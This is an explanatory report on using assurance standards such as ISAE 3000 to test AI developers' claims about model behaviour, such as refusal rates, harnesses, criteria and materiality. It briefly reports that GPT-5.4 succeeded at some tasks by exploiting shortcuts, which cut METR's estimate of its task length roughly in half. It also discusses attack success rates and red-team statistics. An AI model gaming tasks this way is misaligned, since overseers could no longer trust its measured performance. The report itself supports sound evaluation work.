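# Attestation and direct engagements for claims about AI model behaviour

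## The two engagement structures and who does the measuring

In an assurance engagement, an independent person or firm gathers evidence about a piece of information and signs a written conclusion for the people who rely on it. The most familiar example is the audit of a company's accounts, but assurance engagements also cover sustainability reports, compliance with laws and value for money. They have two possible structures, which differ in who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, someone else does the measuring and the independent party checks the result. In a direct engagement, the independent party does the measuring and reports what it found.

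The same choice arises when an AI developer makes a claim about how its model behaves. Suppose that a developer puts 10,000 harmful requests to its newest model, counts 40 with which the model complied, and announces that this rate of 0.4% lies under the company's own limit of 1%. A firm hired to give assurance could go through the developer's test and form a view on whether 40 is the right count. It could also take the model, put the requests to it and publish a count of its own. (The developer and its figures are an invented example.)

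### The parts of an assurance engagement

The international rules for this work are in ISAE 3000 (Revised), a standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). National bodies reissue the text for their members, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did with *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). As the title indicates, the standard covers assurance on almost anything except past financial figures, so it can apply to a claim about a model's behaviour.

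Every engagement has at least three parties. The practitioner is the independent person or firm that performs the engagement and signs the report. The responsible party, usually the developer in the case of an AI model, answers for the thing under examination. The intended users are those the practitioner expects to use the report, such as a regulator or the developer's corporate customers. The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria and produces the result, and the engaging party hires the practitioner and agrees the terms. One of the three parties or an outsider may fill either of these last two roles.

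One company can be the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party, as when a developer tests its own model, publishes the score and hires a firm to check it. But the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user, and the responsible party cannot be the only intended user. If nobody else will use the report, the practitioner and the responsible party may still agree to follow the standard's principles, with a report restricted to the responsible party's use.

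The underlying subject matter is the thing being measured, which here is the behaviour of one named version of the model under stated conditions. The criteria are the benchmarks used to measure it. AI researchers use "benchmark" more narrowly, to mean a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method, which is only part of the criteria. For the invented developer, the criteria include the 10,000 requests, the rule that separates complying from refusing, and the 1% limit. The subject matter information is the result of applying the criteria, which here is 40 of 10,000, or 0.4%, under the limit.

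The published figure is thus separate from the model's behaviour and can be wrong. ISAE 3000 calls any difference between the reported result and the correct one a misstatement, whether deliberate or accidental, and includes omissions. If the developer's scoring program marked 90 half-hearted answers as refusals although the written rule treats them as compliance, the correct count would be 130, or 1.3%, and the claim to be under the limit would fail. A misstatement of that size is material because it matters to the people using the figure.

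The practitioner collects evidence to find out whether such an error exists. The standard distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, which is its quantity, from its appropriateness, which is its quality. The usual procedures are inquiry, inspection, recalculation, observation, outside confirmation, analytical comparison and reperformance, in which the practitioner repeats a step that the developer carried out. Evidence from these procedures is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive".

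The engagement ends in a written report that identifies the criteria and the responsible party, names the measurer if different, summarises the work and gives a conclusion. Where appropriate, the report also describes significant inherent limits of the measurement.

Much paid work on AI models falls outside this definition. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. In consulting, the practitioner gives advice. For example, specialists are consulting if they spend a month trying to provoke bad behaviour from a model and then give the developer a list of weaknesses to fix, no matter how thorough their testing is.

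A competent practitioner who is not an accountant may claim compliance with ISAE 3000 if their profession's ethical rules and their firm's quality controls are at least as demanding as those for accountants. An AI testing institute could therefore sign an ISAE 3000 report if it met these conditions and the rest of the standard.

### Who measures, and what the conclusion is about

Paragraph 12 of ISAE 3000 defines an attestation engagement as one in which "a party other than the practitioner" applies the criteria to the underlying subject matter. In a direct engagement, the practitioner applies the criteria and presents the resulting information in the assurance report or alongside it.

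ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives examples of both structures. An audit of financial statements is an attestation engagement because management prepares the accounts and asserts that they are true and fair, and the auditor gives a conclusion on that assertion. British assurance reports on client assets are direct engagements. They cover whether regulated firms follow the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on what they hold for clients. Management still confirms in writing that it is responsible for the records and that, as far as it knows, it has complied, except for breaches it has already reported. Attestation is more common, and many practitioners hesitate to take on direct engagements because of concerns about independence, unless a law or regulation requires them.

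The measurer in an attestation engagement need not be the developer. If a government institute tested the model and a firm then examined the institute's report, the institute would be the measurer, the developer would remain the responsible party, and the firm would be performing an attestation engagement. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition gives the similar example of a government organisation reporting on a private company's sustainability practices. When management brings in a third party to do the measuring, ICAEW advises the practitioner to find out whether management still takes responsibility for the outcome.

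By definition, an engagement's structure depends only on who does the measuring, regardless of who presents the result. In an attestation engagement, the measurer often presents the result in its own report, but the practitioner may present it in the assurance report instead. ICAEW describes direct engagements as those in which the responsible party presents no information. This rough test usually works, but it fails for an attestation engagement whose result appears only in the assurance report.

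If the practitioner runs the 10,000 requests and the developer then signs a statement accepting the count as its own, the engagement is still direct. The appendix to ISAE 3000 rules out this kind of relabelling. Without the rule, a firm could produce a number, have the client adopt it, and then present its opinion on that number as independent.

Reperformance can make an attestation engagement look like a direct one. A practitioner who reruns 500 of the developer's requests to check the published count has measured something, but only as evidence about the developer's result, so the engagement is still an attestation engagement. It would be direct if the report's conclusion were about the practitioner's own count.

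The two conclusions have different objects. In an attestation engagement the conclusion addresses whether the subject matter information is free from material misstatement. The practitioner may phrase it in any of three ways, which for the invented developer would run roughly as follows:

- on the model and the criteria: in our opinion, the model met the 1% limit, in all material respects;
- on the reported figure and the criteria: in our opinion, the rate of 0.4% accords, in all material respects, with the published test rules;
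- on the developer's statement: in our opinion, the statement that the model complied with 40 of 10,000 requests is fair, in all material respects.

In a direct engagement, the conclusion is about the outcome the practitioner itself reports, for example that the model complied with 46 of the 10,000 requests.

The wording of an opinion can therefore mislead readers about the structure. ISAE 3000 offers "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law" as a model for attestation engagements. ICAEW's example of a direct conclusion, on a company's internal financial controls, begins almost identically: "In our opinion the company maintained, in all material respects, effective internal control". Readers have to look elsewhere in the report to find out who did the measuring.

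### Structure and level of assurance

ISAE 3000 classifies each engagement by its structure and its level of assurance. The level of assurance depends on how far the practitioner reduces engagement risk, which is the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. Engagement risk has up to three components: how prone the information is to error, the chance that the developer's controls miss the error, and the chance that the practitioner's procedures miss it too. The practitioner directly influences only the last.

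In reasonable assurance, the higher level, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. This does not amount to certainty, partly because practitioners test selectively and rely on judgement. In limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk, and reports whether they noticed anything that suggests a material misstatement. The work must still raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". Limited assurance can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance, so the report must summarise what the practitioner did and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

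Either level can go with either structure, which gives four combinations.

| | Attestation engagement | Direct engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The practitioner tests the developer's figure in depth and gives an opinion on whether 40 of 10,000 is materially correct under the stated rules. | The practitioner runs and scores the test in depth and gives an opinion that conveys its own result, say 46 of 10,000. |
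| Limited assurance | The practitioner does less work on the developer's figure and reports whether anything suggests a material misstatement. | The practitioner measures the model with less extensive procedures, presents its result, and reports whether anything suggests that the result is materially misstated. |

A direct engagement may give less assurance than an attestation engagement, even though the independent party does the measuring. A firm that puts 200 requests to the model gets little evidence, because at a true compliance rate of 0.4% it would expect to see fewer than one case of compliance. A firm that inspects the developer's logs for all 10,000 requests and rescores a large share of the answers could learn much more about the same model without running the test itself.

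In a single report, the practitioner may also give separate conclusions on different aspects of the subject matter information, with reasonable assurance on one and limited assurance on another.

### A standard written for attestation engagements

The IAASB wrote the requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements. Under paragraph 2, a practitioner may also apply the standard to direct engagements, "adapted and supplemented as necessary in the engagement circumstances". The examples in the explanatory material are also all attestation engagements, so a practitioner doing direct work has to decide much of the adaptation alone.

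Several requirements of ISAE 3000 need adapting for direct engagements. The standard defines the risk of material misstatement as the risk that the information is wrong "prior to the engagement", but in a direct engagement the information does not exist until the practitioner produces it. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must understand the internal controls over the preparation of the information, which in a direct engagement are largely the practitioner's own. The practitioner must also ask the appropriate party (the responsible party, the measurer or the engaging party) for written confirmation of the measurement. A developer that took no part in the test can confirm that it handed over all relevant information, but it can hardly vouch for a count it did not make.

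### How national standards divide the field

*Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2020) is the UK version of the international standard, published by the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors. It has local additions, mostly on ethics, but its paragraphs 2 and 12 match the international ones apart from the label "(UK)". The council also publishes a web version that it converted from the PDF with an AI tool and that no person has verified, so quotations should come from the PDF.

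Canada has separate standards for the two structures, CSAE 3000 for attestation engagements and CSAE 3001 for direct engagements. The Netherlands does too, with Standard 3000A and Standard 3000D. A Canadian or Dutch practitioner who measures a model directly therefore starts from requirements written for direct engagements.

In the United States, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) calls its whole family of standards "attestation standards", and "attestation engagement" has a wider meaning than in ISAE 3000. Hepp, Reinstein and Weirich, in *Expanding Options for Providing Attestation Services*, list four types. An assertion-based examination gives reasonable assurance on something that the responsible party has measured and made an assertion about. A direct examination gives reasonable assurance without such an assertion. A review gives limited assurance, and an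 agreed-upon procedures engagement gives none. An American "attestation report" on a model could therefore come from a direct engagement in international terms, or from one that is not an assurance engagement.

The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board introduced the direct examination in SSAE No. 21, issued in September 2020 and effective for reports dated on or after 15 June 2022. Previously, an examination required the responsible party to make an assertion, which shut out organisations without the staff or systems to measure the subject matter. *SSAE No. 21 At a Glance* (AICPA, 2020) states that the practitioner in a direct examination obtains reasonable assurance "by measuring or evaluating underlying subject matter against criteria".

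Hepp and colleagues explain that the accountant must ask why the responsible party has not done the measuring or, if it has, why it will not make an assertion. The second question would matter if an AI developer had run its own tests but preferred not to stand behind the results.

Unlike the international scheme, the American one has no direct engagement with limited assurance, so American practitioners have three of the four combinations in the table. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022), a review, which gives limited assurance, calls for an assertion from the responsible party and a reasonable basis for it.

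Direct examinations are also limited by subject matter. The accounting firm EY's *AICPA issues new guidance* (2020) lists the areas where they are not allowed, including compliance attestations and controls at service organisations. It also lists compliance with regulatory requirements among the expected uses, which seems to conflict with the exclusions, but the Journal of Accountancy supports the exclusions. On that basis, an American firm could directly examine a model's failure rate against suitable test criteria, but not the developer's compliance with a regulation.

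These details may change. The Auditing Standards Board is revising the sections on common concepts, assertion-based examinations and reviews, and issued drafts in February and March 2026 with comments due by 30 June (Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

In computer security, attestation has yet another meaning, which is a proof signed by hardware. A chip that holds a secret key signs a record of the software loaded on a machine, and someone elsewhere verifies the signature. Such a proof could show that a server was running a particular set of model weights, but it contains no professional opinion and no information about how often the model complies with harmful requests. A contract that calls for "attestation of the model" should specify which kind of attestation the parties want.

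### Learned behaviour as the thing measured

ISAE 3000 does not specify what the underlying subject matter must be, and a model's behaviour is unusual subject matter. A language model is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training rather than by hand. During training, the program processes large amounts of text and graded examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the output is closer to what the developer wants. Behaviour that arises this way is called learned behaviour.

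Ordinary software is easier to examine than an AI model. If a bank's system locks an account after five wrong passwords, an examiner can read that rule in the code. A developer may have a written policy that its model must refuse to help with fraud, and may have trained the model to follow it, but no line of code in the model enforces the policy. The examiner has to send the model requests and read its answers, and each answer is a sample of what the model might do.

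A language model usually picks each successive piece of text partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply with the identical request a minute later. If each of the 10,000 requests had an independent 0.4% chance of compliance, the count would have a standard deviation of about 6, and most repeat runs would give a count between 28 and 52. A practitioner who reran the test and counted 46 would have no reason, on that number alone, to call the developer's 40 a misstatement.

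The test conditions also affect the figure. The wording of the prompt can turn a refusal into an answer, and so can the standing instructions that a business places ahead of its customers' messages. The harness, the software around the model during a test, controls which tools the model may use and how many attempts each request gets. If the harness allowed five attempts and counted a request if any succeeded, the same independent 0.4% chance per attempt would produce a rate of about 2%, twice the developer's limit, with no change to the model. Developers also save many versions of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and the one tested may differ from the one customers use.

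For these reasons the underlying subject matter has to be the behaviour of a named checkpoint under stated conditions; "the model" is too loose. In an attestation engagement, the test has already happened, and the practitioner must establish which checkpoint and harness the developer used, possibly after the developer has replaced both. In a direct engagement, the practitioner sets the conditions and watches the test run, but still depends on the developer to supply the checkpoint, unless the developer has published the weights.

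## Stating the claim about model behaviour so that it can be tested

A developer can draw very different claims from one test, even when the checkpoint and test conditions are fixed. These range from a count taken from a log file to a judgement about danger to the public. The practitioner has to know which claim the developer is making, because each has its own underlying subject matter and can be wrong in a different way.

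### Four kinds of claim

The invented developer could describe its model in any of these ways:

| Kind of claim | Wording | Underlying subject matter | What would be a misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past result | "We put 10,000 harmful requests to this checkpoint and it complied with 40." | The checkpoint's answers in one completed run | A wrong count, a wrong description of the test, or silence about a run with a worse result |
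| Rate under a stated protocol | "This checkpoint complies with fewer than 1% of requests of this class." | The checkpoint's behaviour over the whole class, under fixed test conditions | A true rate of 1% or more |
| Disposition in deployment | "The model will not help with fraud." | The model's behaviour with every user in every setting, including future ones | A single real case of help with fraud |
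| Judgement of risk | "The risk of serious misuse is very low." | The likelihood and severity of harm in the world | A higher risk, which nobody can establish until "very low" has a definition |

A practitioner can check a past result against records. The answers are fixed once the run is over, so there is a correct count if the scoring rule is clear. Omissions matter as much as counting errors. If the developer ran the test on three harnesses, counted 40, 65 and 110, and published only the 40, the number would be accurate but the claim would still be misstated.

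A claim about a rate also covers requests that nobody has sent, so the 10,000 requests become a sample. If the developer drew them at random from the class and scored the answers correctly, 40 compliances point to a rate between about 0.3% and 0.55% (a 95% confidence interval). If it chose them some other way, the rate can be wrong even when the count is right. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance and fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

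Testing for a failure rate near 1% does not require a large sample. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if certification depends on 299 requests without a failure, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of being certified. This assumes that the trials are roughly independent.

No such number exists for a claim that a model will not do something. If testers can reproduce a harmful output, the model is capable of producing it. According to Kaur, when failures are rare, a clean test is little evidence that the model is incapable, because a capable model would probably have passed too. ISAE 3000 requires an underlying subject matter that is identifiable and can be measured consistently, and "every user in every setting" meets neither requirement.

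Developers still make claims of this type. OpenAI announced its flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), calling it "our most aligned model" and telling customers that they can delegate tasks with greater confidence. To test the alignment claim, a practitioner would need a definition of "aligned" (roughly, behaving as its developers and users intend) and the same measurements for this model and OpenAI's older ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out which tests can support claims about capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about a model's propensities.

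A judgement of risk depends on much more than the model, such as how many people would misuse it, what they could find elsewhere, and how well other safeguards work, so there may be no correct value to check the developer's rating against. The practitioner can still examine a related claim, such as whether the developer followed the procedure in its published policy to reach the rating, or whether the test results it cites are accurate. The conclusion would then cover only the procedure or the results, and a developer could follow its procedure and still misjudge the risk.

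Kaur gives three conditions for inferring behaviour in deployment from a test: enough trials to separate a real difference from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the items tested. A claim about a past result does not have to meet any of them. A claim about a rate requires enough trials and a fair sample of the class of inputs it covers. A claim about deployment must meet all three conditions, and the class is whatever users send.

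### One model with two scores on the same day

A score also can't be interpreted without its protocol. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its operator, ARC Prize, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games.

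The 62.7% came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two runs also used different reasoning effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers, but the gap remains when the effort is the same. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% with Standard and 98.6% with Provider Adapter. At high effort, they were 54.8% and 99.9%.

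Neither score is a misstatement. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with its maker's own features. Paragraph A10 of ISAE 3000 gives a similar example about customer satisfaction. One measurer might count the complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another the repeat purchases within three months, and their results would differ for the same customers. The harness can be specified in the criteria or in the description of the subject matter, as long as readers can see it.

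The error arises when someone leaves the harness out of the claim. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Both reported scores were accurate, but comparing them greatly overstated the improvement. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how much Sol gained from a different harness.

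The invented developer's compliance rate has the same weakness. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates (the share of attempts that get a model to misbehave) often fail to show which system is safer, because many are between unlike things or use measurements of low validity. According to Kaur, such a rate depends jointly on the model, the method of asking, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling.

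### Whether the criteria are suitable

A practitioner may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the intended users can see them. ISAE 3000, which the Financial Reporting Council reissues for the UK, lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. For a model test, most of the criteria are in the evaluation protocol, which specifies the checkpoint, the harness, the sample of prompts, the grader that scores the answers, the number of attempts at each request, and the rule for when testing ends.

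Relevant criteria produce information that helps users decide. A test through a plain chat window has little relevance for a customer whose product gives the model access to email and payments. The answer format can matter too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3 when the models had to pick one correct answer from several. When the test's makers later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format may have hidden an improvement that matters to anyone worried about biological weapons.

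Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect users' decisions. The number of attempts is easy to leave out. Since repeated attempts raise the compliance rate, the criteria might also require the rate after five attempts. They might require results by category too. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests concerned weapons and all 40 compliances were in that category, its rate would be 4%, which readers could not tell from the overall rate of 0.4%.

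Reliability means that different practitioners, applying the criteria in similar circumstances, would get reasonably consistent results. When failures are rare, this depends heavily on the grader. If a scoring program wrongly marks 0.5% of refusals as compliance, it would produce about 50 false compliances among some 9,960 refusals, more than the 40 the developer reported. A written rule with worked examples helps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

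The scoring rule can change a result even when everyone agrees on the facts. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated the length of the tasks GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. According to OpenAI, the first estimate was about 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 when METR excluded runs in which the model had succeeded by exploiting a shortcut. A protocol that does not specify how to treat such runs allows either number.

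Neutral criteria do not favour a particular result, and the stopping rule is usually their weak point. If a model's true rate is exactly 1%, a single run of 10,000 requests gives fewer than 100 compliances about half the time. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes the lowest count has a more than 95% chance of reporting fewer than 100. The protocol should therefore fix the number of requests in advance and require the developer to report every run. It should also protect the sample, since a developer that rewrites requests after seeing the answers can remove the ones its model fails. The international guide allows evaluators to adjust a protocol between runs, but they should document each change, the reason for it and its effect.

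Criteria need to be understandable so that users can interpret the result. "Complied with 0.4%" means little until users know what counted as compliance and what the requests asked for. Giving them the full list of requests is harder, because publishing 10,000 harmful requests could help people misuse a model, and developers could train on them. ISAE 3000 allows criteria that are available only to the intended users. Another option is to publish the scoring rule, the sampling method and a few redacted examples. The practitioner has to judge whether that tells users enough.

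Under paragraph A10, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and vice versa. The level of assurance affects how thoroughly the practitioner checks a result, while the criteria define what a correct result would be. If nobody has defined "compliance", there is no correct figure to compare with the developer's 40, however thorough the check. The practitioner may not accept an engagement with unsuitable criteria as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and even then may not claim that it followed the standard. If only part of the subject matter has suitable criteria, the practitioner can give assurance on that part alone and make clear that the rest is excluded.

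### Where criteria could come from

Under ISAE 3000, practitioners can presume that criteria are suitable if they are "established", meaning that they come from law or from recognised expert bodies with a transparent process, and are relevant to users. If criteria are specially designed for an engagement, the practitioner must do more to show that they are suitable. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that most criteria for AI systems are still specially designed, and that this is the main obstacle to assurance. Brown, whose firm audits AI systems, cites the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, where auditors coped with procedural questions but largely lacked criteria for how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to devise its own.

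A practitioner could borrow from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which sets out 28 questions about how a developer reports its tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. The questions cover the number of test items, the exact model version, the grading process, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. They also cover which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and a developer gets full credit on this point only if it states whether it chose those scores before the test. The standard lets a developer show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which confirms this in the report.

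These questions would help with completeness and understandability, since suitable criteria include rules on presentation and disclosure, but they would not establish that the test was good. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can satisfy the standard even if the evaluation it describes is highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed and colleagues applied it to three detailed model reports from spring 2025, published before the standard existed, and found seven criteria that none of the reports met. For instance, none gave full details of elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's abilities.

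The international guide covers how to run a test but excludes refusal testing, propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results, all of which the invented developer needs. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report the claim, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation method and the checks on validity. The list is sensible, but OpenAI is one of the companies being tested. NIST has a draft guide to benchmark testing, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

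So the criteria for the running example have to be specially designed. Under ISAE 3000, such criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a result or report that misleads users. Ideally, the users or the engaging party also acknowledge that the criteria fit their purposes. A regulator or a group of customers could do this by reading the protocol before the test and objecting to anything missing. Tailoring criteria to each engagement makes results from different audits harder to compare. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* recommends recognised frameworks as a partial remedy.

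### Writing the claim for the running example

A careless version of the invented developer's claim might read: "Our model is safe and refuses harmful requests more than 99% of the time." A practitioner could not test this. "Safe" has no measure, "our model" could be any of several checkpoints, and "harmful requests" could include anything from asking for a rude poem to asking how to make a nerve agent. The reader cannot tell whether an answer that begins with a warning and then gives instructions counts as a refusal. It is also unclear whether "of the time" refers to one test, a class of requests or everything users send.

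Here is a version that a practitioner could test:

> From 1 to 4 September 2026 we sent 10,000 requests, once each, to checkpoint 7, which we released on 8 September. We drew them at random from our bank of 200,000 requests for help with fraud, hacking, weapons and other listed crimes, all in plain English with no attempt to disguise their purpose. The model had no standing instructions and no tools, and we used the default settings. An answer counts as compliance if it gives any usable help towards the crime, even if partial or with a warning. A scoring program graded every answer, and two people regraded a random sample of 500. We fixed the number of requests in advance and report every run. The model complied with 40 requests (0.4%). We estimate that under these conditions it complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in the bank.

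The last two sentences make different claims, and the practitioner can conclude on each separately. The count covers the 10,000 answers on file, but the estimate also covers the other 190,000 requests, so it needs evidence about how the developer drew the sample. The statement that customers received checkpoint 7 is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

The developer also has to specify whether its 1% limit applies to the count or to the underlying rate. The choice makes no difference with 40 compliances, but it would with 90, because the count would be under the limit while the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

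### How large an error matters

The practitioner has to decide how large an error in the figure would be material. ISAE 3000 treats a misstatement as material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of intended users. For the invented developer, a threshold of 60 compliances, which would lift the count from 40 to the limit of 100, is too lax, because a bank choosing between two models would care whether the count was 40 or 90, though both are under 1%. Suppose the practitioner sets materiality at 20 compliances, or 0.2 percentage points, which is half the reported figure. This is a judgement, and another practitioner might defend 10.

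Some errors matter whatever their size. The qualitative factors in ISAE 3000 include whether a misstatement is intentional and whether a result crosses a threshold. The practitioner might therefore treat any deliberate error as material, along with any case of model compliance that the developer left out because it concerned mass-casualty weapons.

Small errors can also add up to a material one. Suppose that the scoring program missed 11 compliances and the developer discarded another 10 because it considered the requests unfair. Neither error reaches 20, but together they total 21, which is material, and the correct count would be 61. Practitioners therefore often plan their work around a lower figure, perhaps 12 here, to allow for undetected errors.

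Chance variation between runs is not an error, so it needs separate treatment. For the claim about the count, the threshold of 20 applies to errors in scoring and reporting the original answers. For the claim about the rate, chance matters because the sample must be large enough to support the estimate. Four compliances in 1,000 requests also make 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval then reaches about 1%, so the test could not rule out a rate at the limit. With 10,000 requests, the interval extends only about 0.14 percentage points above the reported figure, which is within the materiality threshold. Brown points out that the profession has not settled how the randomness of AI systems should affect materiality, so the practitioner should explain the approach in the report.

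The threshold does not depend on the level of assurance. For the same users and purpose, 20 compliances would also be material in a limited assurance engagement, because materiality reflects what users need to know.

### What a narrow claim leaves out

Each detail in the well-written claim makes it easier to test but leaves out something a customer might want to know. The requests were in plain English, but people who want help with fraud may disguise their purpose or try other languages. The model had no tools, though many customers will give it some. OpenAI similarly says that a safeguard test that does not use the strongest attack a determined expert could mount may support only a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting.

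A claim can be narrowed so far that it is precise and repeatable but useless. The developer could restrict the bank to tax fraud, on which its model does best, and report a rate of 0.01%. The practitioner would have grounds to object under ISAE 3000. When an engagement covers only part of a broader subject, the practitioner should consider whether that part is likely to meet users' needs, and whether the client is leaving out more significant areas with worse results. The tax-fraud figure would probably fail that test if customers wanted to know about crime in general.

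Widening the claim costs money and eventually becomes impossible. The developer could add disguised requests, other languages, repeated attempts and common tools, reporting a separate rate for each under a stated protocol. Very rare harms are harder to cover. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 trials, even 100,000 trials without the harm cannot halve the odds that it occurs at that rate rather than at half that rate. This limit applies to tests that send a fixed set of prompts. An attack that usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones gives far more evidence per trial, but someone has to devise it first.

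The invented developer could reasonably keep the claim about 10,000 plain requests and, wherever the 0.4% appears, state beside it that the claim excludes disguised requests, other languages, repeated attempts and tools. A customer who plans to connect the model to a payment system can then see that the 0.4% does not cover that use.

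## Checking whether a law or commitment already fixes the structure

The hypothetical developer now has a claim that a practitioner can test, but they may not be free to choose how it is tested. If a statute, regulation or signed commitment requires the engagement, its text may already specify who measures, against what criteria, and with what level of assurance, though few texts specify all three. The practitioner has to check the primary text for these details, because legislators use "audit", "attest" and "certify" without the meanings that assurance standards give them.

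### Two opinions on internal control, then one

In the 2000s, American companies and their auditors argued over which structure the law required. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404 requires the company's auditor to attest to that assessment and report on it. This looks like an attestation engagement, because management measures and the auditor checks. But section 103 requires an auditing standard under which the auditor tests the controls and presents an evaluation of them, which looks like a direct engagement.

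The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Act created to oversee the auditors of public companies, at first followed both sections. Its Auditing Standard No. 2 of 2004 required one opinion on management's assessment and another on the controls themselves. If management found a serious weakness and reported it honestly, the auditor could give a favourable opinion on the assessment and an adverse one on the controls. Similarly, if an AI developer truthfully reported that its model complied with 130 of 10,000 requests, a practitioner could confirm the figure even though the model exceeded the developer's 1% limit.

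Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced the earlier standard in 2007 and kept only the opinion on the controls. In the accompanying release, *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), the PCAOB reported that the audits had improved companies' controls and financial reporting, but had cost more than expected and sometimes took more effort than an effective audit needed. The board set out to remove unnecessary procedures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the standard before it could take effect, said in its *Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) that the requirement to evaluate management's process was among those removed. The SEC's deputy chief accountant, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, told Compliance Week that dropping the second opinion answered a concern that outside auditors were driving management's evaluation. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives,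 many critics of the old standard thought this was the most important change.

A few commenters told the SEC that the regulators had kept the wrong opinion. They argued that Section 404 refers to management's assessment, so the auditor should give an opinion on that assessment, and that an opinion directly on the controls meant unnecessary and duplicated work. These commenters included the Institute of Management Accountants and ICAEW. ICAEW now uses the Sarbanes-Oxley opinion as its example of a direct engagement.

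The SEC replied that its reading was consistent with both sections of the Act. It argued that an auditor who only evaluated management's work would not necessarily have enough assurance to judge whether management's assessment was correct. It also argued that a single opinion would make clear to investors that the auditor was not judging management's process. An opinion on that process might discourage managers from using their own judgement in designing it, and might raise costs without a matching benefit.

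The SEC's argument about evidence also applies to AI. A practitioner who confirms that a developer followed its testing procedure may still not know whether the model's compliance rate is 0.4%. However, the argument is weaker as a case for direct engagements. It shows that someone independent has to examine the model, and a practitioner in an attestation engagement can also do that by testing the model to check the developer's figure.

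The board also noted that managers see their controls every day and may rely partly on self-assessment. An auditor lacks that daily contact, so has to make inquiries, inspect documents and follow transactions through the system. A developer's staff likewise know their model from constant use, and an outsider cannot gain that knowledge by watching them for a week.

Even after 2007 the structure was not purely direct, because management still publishes its own assessment and the auditor must modify the report if that assessment is not fairly stated. The criteria and the level of assurance are clearer. ICAEW's example of an opinion names as its criteria an established internal control framework published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, and the auditor gives reasonable assurance. Section 103 also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance", but to describe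 what the controls must provide to the company. A practitioner who searched the Act for the phrase could easily mistake this for the level required of the auditor.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

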